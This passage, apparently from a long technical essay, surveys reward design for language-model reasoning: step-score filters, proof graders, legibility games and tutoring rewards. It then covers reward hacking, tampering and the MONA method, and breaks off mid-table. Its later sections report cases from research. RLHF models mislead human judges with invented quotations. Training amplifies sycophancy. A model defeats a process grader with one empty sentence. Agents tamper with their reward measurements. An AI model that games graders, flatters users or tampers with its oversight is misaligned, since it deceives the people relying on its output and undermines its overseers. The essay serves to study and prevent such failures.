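With $\alpha$ at 0.4, a wrong answer with steps that score 0.9 earns 0.54, while a right answer with steps that score 0.1 earns 0.46. A right answer is guaranteed to earn more than a wrong one only if $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

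Another method is to reward a response only if its answer is right and its reasoning is sound, so that a well-written wrong answer receives nothing. But a weak model may rarely meet this standard. In the logic experiment by Chen and colleagues, only 9% of the initial responses to the hard problems did. If all the problems were equally hard, 47% of groups of eight responses would contain no such response, and the model would learn nothing from those groups under GRPO. With a reward for the answer alone, which was right 46% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups would be uninformative. Chen and colleagues gave partial credit of 0.3 for a right answer with a faulty step, which lets the model learn from groups where no response is fully correct but some answers are right.

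Some developers use step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, as in *VeriGate*. Compared with training on answers alone, its method raised average accuracy on six tests by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 12% for one with seven billion. *P2S*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, also gives answers priority over step scores. Its step score measures how much the reasoning so far raises the probability of the rest of a reference solution, which the model wrote after being shown the answer. Later steps count more in the average, to give the model a "grace period" for exploring at the start.

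These rules suit hidden reasoning better than text written for a reader. A pupil reads from the top, so an early mistake is as bad as a late one. And if even one answer in the group is right, the step scores have no effect, so Ana's flawed solution would get as much reward as a sound one.

### Step scores as a filter

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use step scores only to choose which responses to train on. Their method is called PROF, short for "process consistency filter":

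1. The model writes more responses to a problem than it will train on, for example 16 instead of eight.
2. A program sorts them into right and wrong answers.
3. A PRM scores every step, and the method averages the scores for each response. Responses with just one step or with too many receive a penalty.
4. The method decides how many right and wrong answers to keep, making the two numbers as equal as possible.
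5. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the highest averages. One version, PROF-POS, picks the wrong answers at random, and another, PROF-BOTH, keeps the ones with the lowest averages.
6. GRPO trains on the remaining responses, with the answer check as the only reward.

Suppose six of eight responses are right and the method keeps four. It keeps the two wrong responses, which get an advantage of −1, and the two right ones with the best steps, which get +1. A right answer with flawed steps is likely to be among the four it drops, so training neither encourages nor punishes it. A reward that required sound steps would count it as a failure.

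The PRM's score is never part of the reward, so the model has less to gain from writing text that the PRM scores highly. Ye and colleagues compared this method with adding the average step score to the answer reward. The figures are average accuracies on five maths tests.

| Model | Answers only | Step scores added | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
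| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the scores lowered accuracy for all three models. The models learned to write long, repetitive steps that raised their average score, as the filler does in the table of rules above. PROF-POS did better than training with answers alone in every case, but PROF-BOTH did slightly worse on the LLaMA model. Ye and colleagues consider PROF-POS the safer version when the PRM is unreliable.

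The effect on soundness was smaller. Before training, 26% of the 7B model's correct answers had flawed reasoning, according to a judge model. Dropping the half of the correct answers with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. After training, 8% of correct answers had flawed reasoning with answer rewards alone, compared with 6% with PROF.

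PROF also can't improve the steps once a model gets every answer to a problem right. The method then keeps the right answers with the best steps, but they all have the same reward, so their advantages are 0.

### Checking the grader of a proof

Proofs often have no final answer to check, so the grader's judgement has to supply the whole reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs in ordinary mathematical language. It lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had graded a sample of proofs in the same way, and the grader's reward was higher the closer its score $s'$ came to their score $s$:

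$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward has a loophole, because a grader that gives a bad proof 0 gets full marks even if it invents the mistakes it lists. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the listed problems are real and justify the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by that rating. The average quality of the grader's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores were as accurate as before.

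The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its response contains a proof and a report on that proof in the grader's format. If $R_Y$ is the grader's score for the proof and $R_Z$ is the reward for the report, the total is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

$R_Z$ is $R_{\text{score}}$ for the model's score of its own proof, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the report. If the meta-verifier gives full marks to every accurate report, the possible rewards include these:

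| Proof | The model's own report | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Says it is complete | 1.00 |
| Small gap | Admits the gap | 0.62 |
| Small gap | Says it is complete | At most 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | Admits the flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Says it is complete | 0 |

The model gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and a far higher one for fixing the flaw before it finishes. An honest report is useful to the reader even if the proof fails, because it shows which step not to trust.

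The meta-verifier examines only the problems that the grader lists, so it can catch false alarms but not errors that the grader missed. To catch missed errors, Shao and colleagues run the grader many times. If a grader notices a subtle mistake only 5% of the time, there is about a 4% chance that 64 independent attempts will all miss it. Attempts by the same model aren't fully independent, however, so the real chance is probably higher.

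Human graders found that the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. The model used a lot of computing to get these results. For each problem, it first wrote 64 proofs and 64 reports on each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

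### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

A rigorous proof can still be hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make solutions to grade-school maths problems easier to check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family by rewarding only right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one response, and its text later became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

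The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution's answer was right. A much larger prover wrote solutions in one of two roles. It had to convince the verifier with right answers in the helpful role and with wrong answers in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones.

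In the version that worked best, a solution that was less convincing than average for its problem and role got −1. Any other solution got its score relative to the average, made negative if the answer didn't suit the role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving a fixed penalty to every answer that didn't suit the role and the verifier's score to the rest, but this worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

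Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and correct much more often. But they were correct less often than solutions from the model trained only on answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The method worked with a verifier that had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that people found hard to check.

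Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. The first learns only to get the right answer. The second, the translator, learns to turn the first model's solution into a form that a weaker model can check, without changing the answer. People can then read the translation instead of the original solution. That suits someone who wants to check the answer or learn a method, as long as the translation is sound.

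Being easy to check in 45 seconds is also a narrow goal. A page of small arithmetic steps might pass easily, while a short explanation of why the method works takes longer to judge.

### Conversations

In tutoring, the obvious reward is whether the pupil ends up with the right answer, and the easiest way for a tutor to earn it is to give the answer. Suppose a pupil gets a certain kind of problem right 30% of the time alone, 70% of the time with good hints, and always when the tutor gives the answer. The tutor's reward then averages 0.7 for giving hints and 1 for giving the answer.

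One remedy is a judge model that checks for this behaviour. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) includes the instructions for a judge that reads the whole conversation and must reject it if the tutor gives the full answer at the start or solves key steps without involving the student. In one example, a student asks for the limit of $\sin(5x)/x$ as $x$ approaches 0, and the judge rejects the tutor for answering immediately.

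If a rejected conversation loses a fixed number of points, developers have to choose that number carefully. In the example above, a penalty of more than 0.3 makes hints the better choice. For a pupil who succeeds only 40% of the time with hints, the penalty has to be more than 0.6. A very large penalty could make the tutor avoid explanations that the pupil needs.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) instead changes how the reward measures learning, so it needs no such penalty. For example, a developer could test the pupil on a new problem of the same kind. If the pupil solves it 30% of the time after being told the first answer and 60% of the time after getting hints, the tutor earns a higher reward for giving hints.

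Training requires far more conversations than real pupils could provide, so developers simulate pupils. Models told to act confused make artificial mistakes and learn unnaturally well. *The Assistance Dilemma* therefore uses an ordinary language model, which makes real mistakes, as the student and keeps it unchanged while the tutor is trained. Its tutors scored higher for teaching than the models they started from at every size tested, and they remained as good at diagnosing mistakes.

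*StudentSim* (2026) trains a chess tutor using a simulated student, which is itself trained on records of real students. The tutor sees a position and a student's bad move and offers guidance. The simulated student then picks a new move, and the tutor's reward depends on how much better that move is, according to the chess program Stockfish. In a study with human experts, this tutor did better than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student.

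Stockfish can rate a chess move very reliably, but a tutor rewarded only for improving the student's moves could simply name the best move. *StudentSim* describes small additional scorers for style and perception, which developers can adapt to the kind of student they have in mind.

### Costs and disagreements

Producing any of these scores takes work, although models now do more of it. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written by models were about as good as those written by physicians, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* used no new human grades in its last two rounds of training. Gunjal and colleagues still needed reference answers from experts at the start, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* needed proofs that experts had graded.

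Judging can also be expensive. With 16 responses per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, checking each criterion separately takes 120 calls to the judge per prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reduces this to 16 by having the judge assess all the criteria for a response in a single call. A cheaper judge makes more mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on medical criteria. GPT-4o-mini matched that verdict 83% of the time, and the much more expensive GPT-OSS-120B matched it 92% of the time.

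More computing doesn't help if readers want different things. Wang, Gao and colleagues based their ideal note on advice from internal medicine specialists. When they asked physicians in obstetrics and emergency medicine, many disagreed about how long a note should be and whether it was for other doctors or for the patient. Averaging their preferences could produce a medium-length note that suits none of them. It may be better to train separate reward models, or to state the intended reader in the prompt and rubric.

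Rewarding one style of solution can also make a model's writing less varied. Suppose ten solutions to a geometry problem all have correct answers and sound reasoning. Six use algebra, which the PRM scores at 0.9, and four use a diagram, which it scores at 0.8. A filter that keeps the five highest-scoring solutions keeps only algebra, although some pupils would understand the diagrams more easily. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this risk for PROF but didn't measure it. When they added step scores to the reward, however, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable its next token is, fell quickly towards zero, so repeated attempts at a problem would have produced nearly the same text.

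## What reward hacking means when the path is the product

When Ye and colleagues added step scores to the answer reward, their models wrote repetitive, high-scoring steps and solved fewer problems. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward while failing at what the reward was meant to represent. It is easy to recognise when the answers get worse, but harder when they are right and only the text around them has changed.

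Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call the reward used in training the *proxy*, and the reward that measures what people actually want the *true reward*. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{but} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

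Changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, three rooms that matter equally to their owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two clean. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, an option the owner likes less never scores higher than one the owner prefers, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

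But if the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean, this second proxy is hackable. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom 90% of the time earns 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 1.9 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Language models choose their tokens at random, so almost any reward for text is hackable in this sense.

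That doesn't mean a model will hack it, because the definition also counts policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues mention an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such an agent would get low proxy reward and very high true reward.

### A boat and a Go move

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on these points, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

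In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, AlphaGo played move 37, which DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes as having a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, as Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*, but it proved decisive about a hundred moves later.

Under this definition, the boat's circling is reward hacking but Move 37 is not. Circling instead of racing earned the boat more points but made it less likely to finish the race. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which was what its developers wanted, so any legal move that raised its expected reward also served their goal, however odd the move looked.

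So the difference lies in the goal, not the behaviour. If OpenAI had only wanted to know how many points its algorithm could collect, the lagoon would have been a clever discovery. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) make this point about Atari games, where researchers testing a learning algorithm can treat an exploited loophole as a good sign. They place move 37 and gaming behaviour on one spectrum and write that there is no objective way to distinguish between them.

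That is true of the behaviour taken alone. Stating the goal reduces the problem, but people rarely state it in full. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block over instead. They attribute the boat's behaviour to the points along the course, which were a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based. The reward for the bicycle that circled its starting point had the same fault.

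### When the reward ignores part of the product

An answer check gives a sound solution and a flawed one the same reward when both reach the correct answer. If the flawed approach reaches it even slightly more often, it earns more reward on average than the sound one.

Suppose a sound solution is worth 1 to a pupil, a flawed solution with the right answer is worth 0.4, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. One model writes sound solutions 90% of the time and gets the answer wrong the other 10%. A second model always reaches the right answer by flawed steps. Switching from the first model to the second raises the average answer reward from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the average value to the pupil from 0.9 to 0.4. A similar example can be built from any two paths that get the same score from an answer check but that a user can tell apart, so an answer check is hackable whenever the path matters in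 its own right.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe every such reward as a lossy compression of what people want. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can end up with the same score, and training then moves towards whichever is easier to produce. What the reader gets depends on what the compression left out:

| Failure | What the training reward measures | What the reader gets |
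|---|---|---|
| Right answer, spoiled path | The final answer | A false step, or a shortcut in place of the reasoning |
| Pleasing text, wrong content | Approval by people, or a prediction of it | A convincing mistake |
| Steps written for the grader | A grader's score for each step | Text that resembles reasoning |

The spoiled path already appeared in the experiments on answer rewards. It includes solution hacking and ordinary errors that happen to cancel out. The other two failures come from attempts to reward more than the answer.

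### Pleasing text with wrong content

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained on people's judgements of whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in text.

The researchers used RLHF to train models with seven billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers paid people to judge 250 outputs from before and after training. The judges had the story and three minutes for each question, or ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

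| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Model trained on ratings of such arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story | Model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Program | The two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so the gain in approval came mostly from wrong outputs that looked better. One argument about academic publishing included an invented quotation full of figures in the billions, and the judge wrote that the statistics supported the answer. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its layout was clear enough for the judge to find the mistake.

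In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious faults. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but during training the code cut them off so early that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models were never given the story. Since neither the model nor the reward model could determine which answer was right, training could only reward more persuasive arguments.

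Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general preference model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the grader. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

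In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original researchers defend their setup by saying that cutting off long texts is common outside the largest laboratories, and that real people who check a model's answers don't have time to read long articles either. This fairly describes some supervision, but the original paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction.

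The critique does not refute all of the evidence, because Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and none of the work with human judges. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a limit on length may have encouraged dense code, but the team would be surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. The safest conclusion is that training on approval makes a model more persuasive but no more correct when neither the grader nor the model can establish what is correct. When both can, being right is often the easiest way to win approval.

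### Agreement and flattery

A grader can also know the truth and still prefer something else. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study *sycophancy*, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Their starting point is the policy that RLHF would reach if it could optimise perfectly:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

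Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization for the score. Training makes each response more or less likely according to its score.

Suppose a user insists that 7 × 8 is 54. The untrained model agrees 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model agrees 40% of the time, and with $\beta$ at 0.5 it agrees 65% of the time. If the untrained model had agreed only 1% of the time, training with $\beta$ at 1 would raise that to just under 3%. A model that rarely agrees with an error before training is therefore largely protected from a biased reward.

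Checking average scores can miss the problem. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreement scores 0 in 90% of cases and 4 in the other 10%, perhaps because the reply is especially charming. Corrections score higher on average (1 against 0.4). With $\beta$ at 4, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. With $\beta$ at 1, it rises to 37%, because a lower $\beta$ gives the few very high scores much more weight. A developer who tested the model after light training would see an improvement and might continue training.

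Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the comparisons people supply. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this gap predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents training from increasing sycophancy.

The best-known case in a public product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Shapira and colleagues refer to an account in which OpenAI attributed a regression of this kind to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Chandna and colleagues doubt the earlier experiment, but they accept that training on feedback from users, as distinct from paid annotators, has produced misleading behaviour in real products. The distinction makes sense for flattery, because someone who wrote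 a business plan has a stake in whether it is brilliant and an annotator does not.

Flattery is also hard to detect by checking answers. A reply can correctly list every weakness of the business plan and still leave the owner overconfident through its praise.

### Steps written for the grader

Rewarding steps should make it harder for a model to earn reward with a convincing mistake, but only if the grader can recognise the mistake. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 2024 AIME problems, with scores from one of two openly available PRMs as the only reward. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, and the reward was its score after the last step. Qwen's PRM looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score of any step.

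| | Skywork PRM (1.5 billion parameters) | Qwen PRM (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| PRM reward after training | Above 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Right answers | 3–4% at best | 0% |
| What the model learned to write | Elaborate but flawed reasoning | One sentence without any maths |

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps. By then the model answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". The PRM gave this response a high reward because the sentence contains no mistake.

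To measure how much of the higher Skywork PRM score came from style, the researchers had the trained model's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions had averaged 0.246. The trained model's averaged 0.641 before rewording and 0.472 after. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on the wording. The remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning either, because almost none of the answers during training were right.

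Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent text and don't verify reasoning, but their own tests on ordinary solutions gave more favorable results. Rewording those solutions changed the scores by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer fitted it, lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.85 and that of a larger Skywork PRM by 0.45. But deleting the question altogether lowered the Qwen PRM's score by only 0.07. These PRMs evidently check more than fluency, though not enough to stay reliable when a model trains against them.

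Resistance to one kind of attack is also weak evidence of resistance to another. The researchers searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. One raised the small Skywork PRM's score from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems outside the search. No string they found worked on the Qwen PRM, though a single empty sentence defeated it in training.

Karpathy told his story of the judge that gave full marks to "dhdhdhdh" when Patel asked why laboratories weren't rewarding individual steps in a solution. But the judge rated whole solutions, so the story is evidence about learned graders in general, not step rewards in particular. Karpathy guessed that one can train against such a judge for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000. DeepSeek trained R1 against learned reward models for 400 steps, so the limit must vary a good deal with the task and the grader.

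### Are step rewards easier to hack than answer rewards?

Process rewards are arguably harder to hack when an unsound solution has to pass a check on its steps as well as on its answer. The clearest example is the formal prover in the logic experiment by Chen and colleagues. To hack that reward with an invalid deduction, the model would have had to find a fault in the prover.

The opposing argument is that training can raise a grader's error rate. Suppose 40% of unsound solutions reach the right answer, and a PRM wrongly approves 10% of unsound solutions. If these errors are independent, only 4% of unsound solutions pass both checks, but training makes those solutions more common. If they share a feature that the PRM overrates, such as a confident opening plan, the model can learn to put it into every response. The PRM may then approve nearly all unsound solutions, leaving only the answer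 check to reject any. A good score on a test such as ProcessBench doesn't rule this out, because the test's solutions come from models that weren't trained against the grader.

The wording of a response can't change the result of comparing two numbers. Answer checks still have weak spots, and Cheng and colleagues found that theirs accepted long, repetitive responses. But an answer check has far fewer places to look for weak spots than a network with billions of parameters. Karpathy partly explains laboratories' preference for answer checks this way. Checking an answer is an equality test, while nobody has an obvious automatic way to give credit for a partial solution.

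Which case applies depends on how steps are graded, whether the final answer is checked, and how step scores are combined. A fixed rule for checking steps is much safer than a learned grader. A learned grader is safer if only responses with the right answer earn a reward, a requirement that would have given the empty sentence a reward of 0. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining a learned grader with an answer check for this reason. Changing how step scores are combined can't replace an answer check. Cheng and colleagues prevented one collapse by valuing a response by its worst step, but this wouldn't catch a response with no mathematical steps, because it has no bad steps.

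Task difficulty may matter just as much. The model that Tiwari and colleagues trained could solve almost none of the AIME problems, and the model that read shortened stories couldn't find the answers. Both models had almost no way to raise their reward by doing the task honestly. A model that already solves a fair share of its problems can raise its reward by learning to solve more of them, at least early in training.

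Whether a learned step grader helps also depends on who uses the text. A pupil who reads the steps may still benefit from it, but for a program that only needs the number of overdue invoices, it adds little except a new way for the model to hack the reward.

### Padding, bad reasons and welcome shortcuts

Some behaviour is hard to classify from the text alone, because the definition depends on whether training rewarded the behaviour and whether it leaves the user worse off.

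Padding is the easiest of these cases. Mahmoud and colleagues found that medical answers became less concise. If the rubrics caused this, and a patient would have preferred a shorter answer, it was reward hacking. The same extra sentences might not harm a pupil who needs every step spelled out. Padding in hidden reasoning makes the user wait longer and pay more, but it doesn't worsen the text they read. A model that learned to ramble from its training text, and was never rewarded for it, writes badly but isn't reward hacking.

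A correct answer with a false reason is harder to classify. Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime and replies, "No, because numbers ending in 1 are never prime." The answer is right, since 91 is 7 × 13, but the reason is false. This does no harm to someone who only wanted a yes or no, but a pupil who believes the reason will wrongly conclude that 31 and 41 are not prime. If a reward for correct answers taught the model to reply like this instead of giving a proper explanation, the reply is reward hacking for the pupil but not for the user who only wanted the answer.

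The experiments on persuasion don't measure whether the model's arguments are honest. Wen, Zhong and colleagues counted an answer about a story as correct if the model chose the right option, whatever argument it gave, so the right option supported by a made-up quotation still counted as correct. The 72% accuracy that Chandna and colleagues reached also shows only that the model chose better answers.

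A welcome shortcut is the textual equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. A model asked which day comes 1,000 days after a Monday could count through the weeks, or it could divide 1,000 by 7, find a remainder of 6 and answer "Sunday". The shortcut is quicker, more reliable and easier to follow, so the reward and the value to the user rise together, and this isn't reward hacking. An examiner testing patient counting would disagree, but only because they want something else from the answer.

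Step rewards can make the opposite error in this case. A grader that compares each step with a reference solution would give the division no credit if the reference counted weeks. A grader trained on the judgments of professional Go players might have marked down move 37, since the commentators did at first. That penalty would only do harm in Go, where a move can win without anyone understanding it. But a step that no reader can follow makes an explanation worse, even if the step is correct.

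### Reward hacking and ordinary mistakes

If the true reward includes everything readers care about, any bad output may seem to count as reward hacking. The definition by Skalse and colleagues is open to this objection because it makes nearly every proxy hackable. They call it "arguably too strict".

A narrower definition comes from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. They add two requirements. First, the proxy has to be a reasonable one, which they take to mean that it is correlated with the true reward under a *reference policy*, such as the model before this stage of training. If a developer accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, training would make the model worse, but nobody would call that hacking. Second, the policy that is best for the proxy has to be worse than the reference policy by the true reward:

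$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Training that brings less improvement than hoped is then disappointing but not a hack. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this version and notes that it is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

This excludes most bad outputs. If a model gives a wrong date because it never learned the right one, that isn't a hack, because no reward made the error more likely. Shapira and colleagues' definition of sycophancy likewise excludes errors that a model makes even when the user has expressed no opinion. A developer can distinguish sycophancy from ordinary error by asking the same question with and without the user's false belief. More generally, a developer can check whether the bad output scores higher than a better one, and whether it becomes more common as training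 continues.

Whether training helps also depends heavily on the value people put on a flawed text. In the logic experiment, training on answers raised sound solutions from 9% to 22% of responses and unsound ones with the right answer from 37% to 69%. Suppose a sound solution is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0 because the reader notices and discards it, and an unsound solution with the right answer does harm $c$ because the reader believes it. The average value was $0.09 - 0.37c$ before training and $0.22 - 0.69c$ afterwards, so training lowered it only if $c$ is above about 0.4. Readers gained from the training if flawed solutions merely failed to help them, but may have lost if they learned false rules from those solutions.

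Whether the persuasion experiment crosses the threshold also depends on what one counts. If only the model's choices matter, it doesn't clearly do so, because training on general preferences changed them little. If the reader's final answer matters, the trained model was worse than the one it started from, since the judges' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. Because the stories were shortened, these figures don't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. But someone who asks a model to explain a story relies on the explanation, so their own error rate is closer to the true reward than the model's is.

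## Whether rewarding the process makes models safer

An agent that can act in the world may be able to change the measurement that determines its reward. Suppose an agent runs an online shop and its monthly reward is the shop's average customer rating. It could earn a better rating by packing orders more carefully, or by sending the rating form only to customers who seem pleased. If the second method works better, training on ratings reinforces it.

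Some researchers have proposed process rewards mainly to stop training from encouraging actions of this kind, rather than to find right answers sooner or give readers better text.

### The argument from tampering

Interfering with the source of one's own reward is called *tampering*. The argument that process rewards prevent it has three premises:

1. A reward for results reinforces any action that raises the measured result, including tampering.
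2. If a judge scores each step without seeing its consequences, and training uses only that score for the step, the consequences can't make the step more likely.
3. Judges can recognise good steps well enough for the model to learn something useful.

If all three hold, training gives the shop agent no reason to choose who rates it. A manager who reads the plan to survey only pleased customers would probably reject it. Even if the manager sees nothing wrong, the higher ratings a month later don't raise the plan's score.

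Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) of the research organisation Ought based a safety strategy on process supervision. They compare two ways to train an AI system that advises a business. One rewards decisions that turn out to be profitable, and the other rewards decisions that look good in advance to a well-informed supervisor. They expect very capable systems trained on profitability to eventually corrupt sensors or institutions if that is an easier way to score well. People already trust some things because of the process behind them. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its parts and deployment plan were well understood, although nobody had launched one like it.

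Their other reason, which is unrelated to tampering, is that a supervisor can judge the reasoning behind a vaccine policy or a thirty-year forecast today, while the results arrive too late to train on.

Uesato and colleagues apply the argument to their hypothetical assistant that steers users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action instead of their overall satisfaction, the assistant may still change what they want, but the change doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. Developers could instead keep the satisfaction score and penalise any tampering they detect, but it is hard to tell whether a system has influenced someone's preferences.

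Several of the process rewards in earlier sections don't satisfy the second premise. *Math-Shepherd* labels a step by completing the solution and checking the answer, so the label depends on the step's consequences. The process version of GRPO adds the scores of all later steps to a step's credit, so a step can get more credit by making later steps look better. Potential-based shaping can't remove the incentive to tamper either, because it doesn't change how policies rank, so if tampering earned the most reward before shaping, it still does afterwards.

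The PRM training in the 2022 experiments came closer. Uesato and colleagues treated each step of a solution as a separate episode, so a step received no direct reward for the answer it led to. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM picked one, and the model continued from there.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned the argument into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted, but the person or model approving each step considers its later effects.

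The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn its high reward, with neither step sufficient alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step $i$ to maximise the expected value of

$$r_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the immediate reward and the sum covers all later rewards. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's approval $r_i^A$:

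$$r_i + r_i^A$$

For each step, training works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action is for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
3. The algorithm updates the agent using the approval and any immediate reward.
4. The agent continues, but rewards for later steps don't flow back to this one.

The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step makes sense. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent's incentive extends only to the current step. The MONA agent still has an incentive to win undeserved approval for that step.

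In the first test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote the program. A judge model checked whether the test cases were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward was the share of those test cases that the program passed. The invented scores below show the difference between the two methods.

| Test cases | Score for the test cases | Score for the program | Ordinary credit for writing the test cases | MONA credit for writing them |
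|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
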